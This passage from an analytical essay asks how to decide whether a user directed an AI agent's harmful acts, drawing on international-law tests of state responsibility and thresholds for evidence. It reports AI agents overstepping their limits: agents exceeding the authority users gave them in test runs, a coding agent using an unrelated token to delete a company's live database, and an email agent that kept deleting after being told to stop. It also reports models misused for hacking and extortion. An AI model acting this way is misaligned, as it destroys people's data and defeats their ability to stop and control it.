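The tribunal's assumption about obedience is also weaker for agents. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The figure comes from tests and counts any excess of authority, so it doesn't measure how often AI crimes happen without an order. But it does make it unsafe to assume that a user wanted everything their agent did. The overall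 control test is better for deciding who should answer for a proxy than for finding out who chose what.

Article 8 fits best because instructions are enough, even without control. The thief who ordered the theft and then threw away the password would satisfy Article 8. It also provides a test for unauthorised acts, which is whether they were incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking into the retailer through a neglected server was incidental to stealing the records, but wiping the backups probably went beyond the mission.

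The tests give different results when a lawful task goes wrong, as MJ Rathbun's bug fixing did. In an example from the ICTY, a state asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The tribunal would hold the state responsible because the state had asked for the work. Under Article 8, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will act unlawfully in carrying them out. Article 8's rule is better for deciding whether a person directed an agent, because a user who asked for bug fixes did not choose an attack.

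The International Law Commission also treats a state as responsible for conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. A user who boasts about what an agent did might reasonably be held responsible for it on similar grounds. But the boast came after the act, so it is evidence that the user directed the agent only if it reveals an earlier decision.

AI agents differ seriously from human proxies because they cannot be put on trial. When the court declined to treat the contras' abuses as acts of the United States, the contras themselves were still answerable for them. If a user is found not to have directed an AI agent, there may be only the provider left to answer, or no one. That is a reason to look at what duties other people had, not to loosen the standard for finding that the user directed the agent. In the Srebrenica case, the court found that Serbia had not committed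 the genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it.

### What the finding changes

If human direction was high, the provider will normally ban the user and may refer them to the police. The model may also need correction, since carrying out an extortion on request is a fault in the model. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. It also improved the classifiers, or automatic filters, that it uses to detect hacking.

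If the user gave little direction and the agent departed from its instructions, banning the user achieves little, because the model may do the same for somebody else. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The provider should ask why the model did that, and PocketOS should ask why the agent could read such a powerful token.

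AI developers often have some safeguards against people misusing a model and others, here called autonomy safeguards, against a model acting contrary to what people want. Giving the whole operation a single label would bring in only one kind. The invented fraud calls for misuse safeguards because of the false recovery service, and for autonomy safeguards because of the threats before day 10. GTG-1002 is mainly a misuse case, but the agent's high initiative is also evidence of how much a model can do unattended, which helps in judging whether the autonomy safeguards are strong enough.

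The finding won't necessarily settle who is liable. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies, Stan (2026) concluded in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law was unclear on this question.

### The cost of a wrong finding

Wrongly finding that a person directed an agent's operation means punishing someone who may have done nothing worse than start the agent. SmarterArticles recounts that in February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting them anyway and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. The inbox was her own, but if it had been a client's, an assessor who saw only that her agent had deleted the emails might have blamed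 her, even though both of her instructions are strong evidence that she didn't want it to.

This kind of error also leaves the fault in the model. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, and customers start a million runs a week, the harm will happen about 100 times a week until somebody corrects the fault.

A wrong finding that no one directed the agent lets a criminal continue and sends engineers to look for a fault that isn't there. Other users also learn what to say when caught. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility and that AI cannot act independently at all. Higgins cites a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, apparently without any restriction against doing so. Brinsa similarly calls "rogue" an alibi, and approves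 of how Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

Apparently nobody directed the agent to make the deletion at PocketOS, which suggests that agents can act independently. "The agent did it" is still a poor excuse for a company that gave the agent its access. Recording the agent's initiative as high describes how the harm happened without excusing the people who made it possible.

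How sure an assessor needs to be that a person directed the agent depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Let *F* be the harm from a false finding of direction and *M* the harm from missing a true one. A finding of direction is then worth making if its probability is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 91% if a false finding is ten times as harmful. Shambaugh estimated a 25% chance that a person decided on the attack. At that probability, acting against the user as the attack's director would make sense only if missing a true finding were more than three times as harmful as making a false one.

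International judges also require stronger proof for more serious allegations. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, the court requires "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity against a state and for attributing the acts to that state. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

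A prosecutor has to meet a high standard because a conviction is hard to undo. A provider has less drastic options, such as suspending an account for a week while it reruns the agent, and a much lower probability can justify those. If the records don't support a finding either way, the entry for direction should be "unknown", but the provider can still suspend the account while it tests the model.
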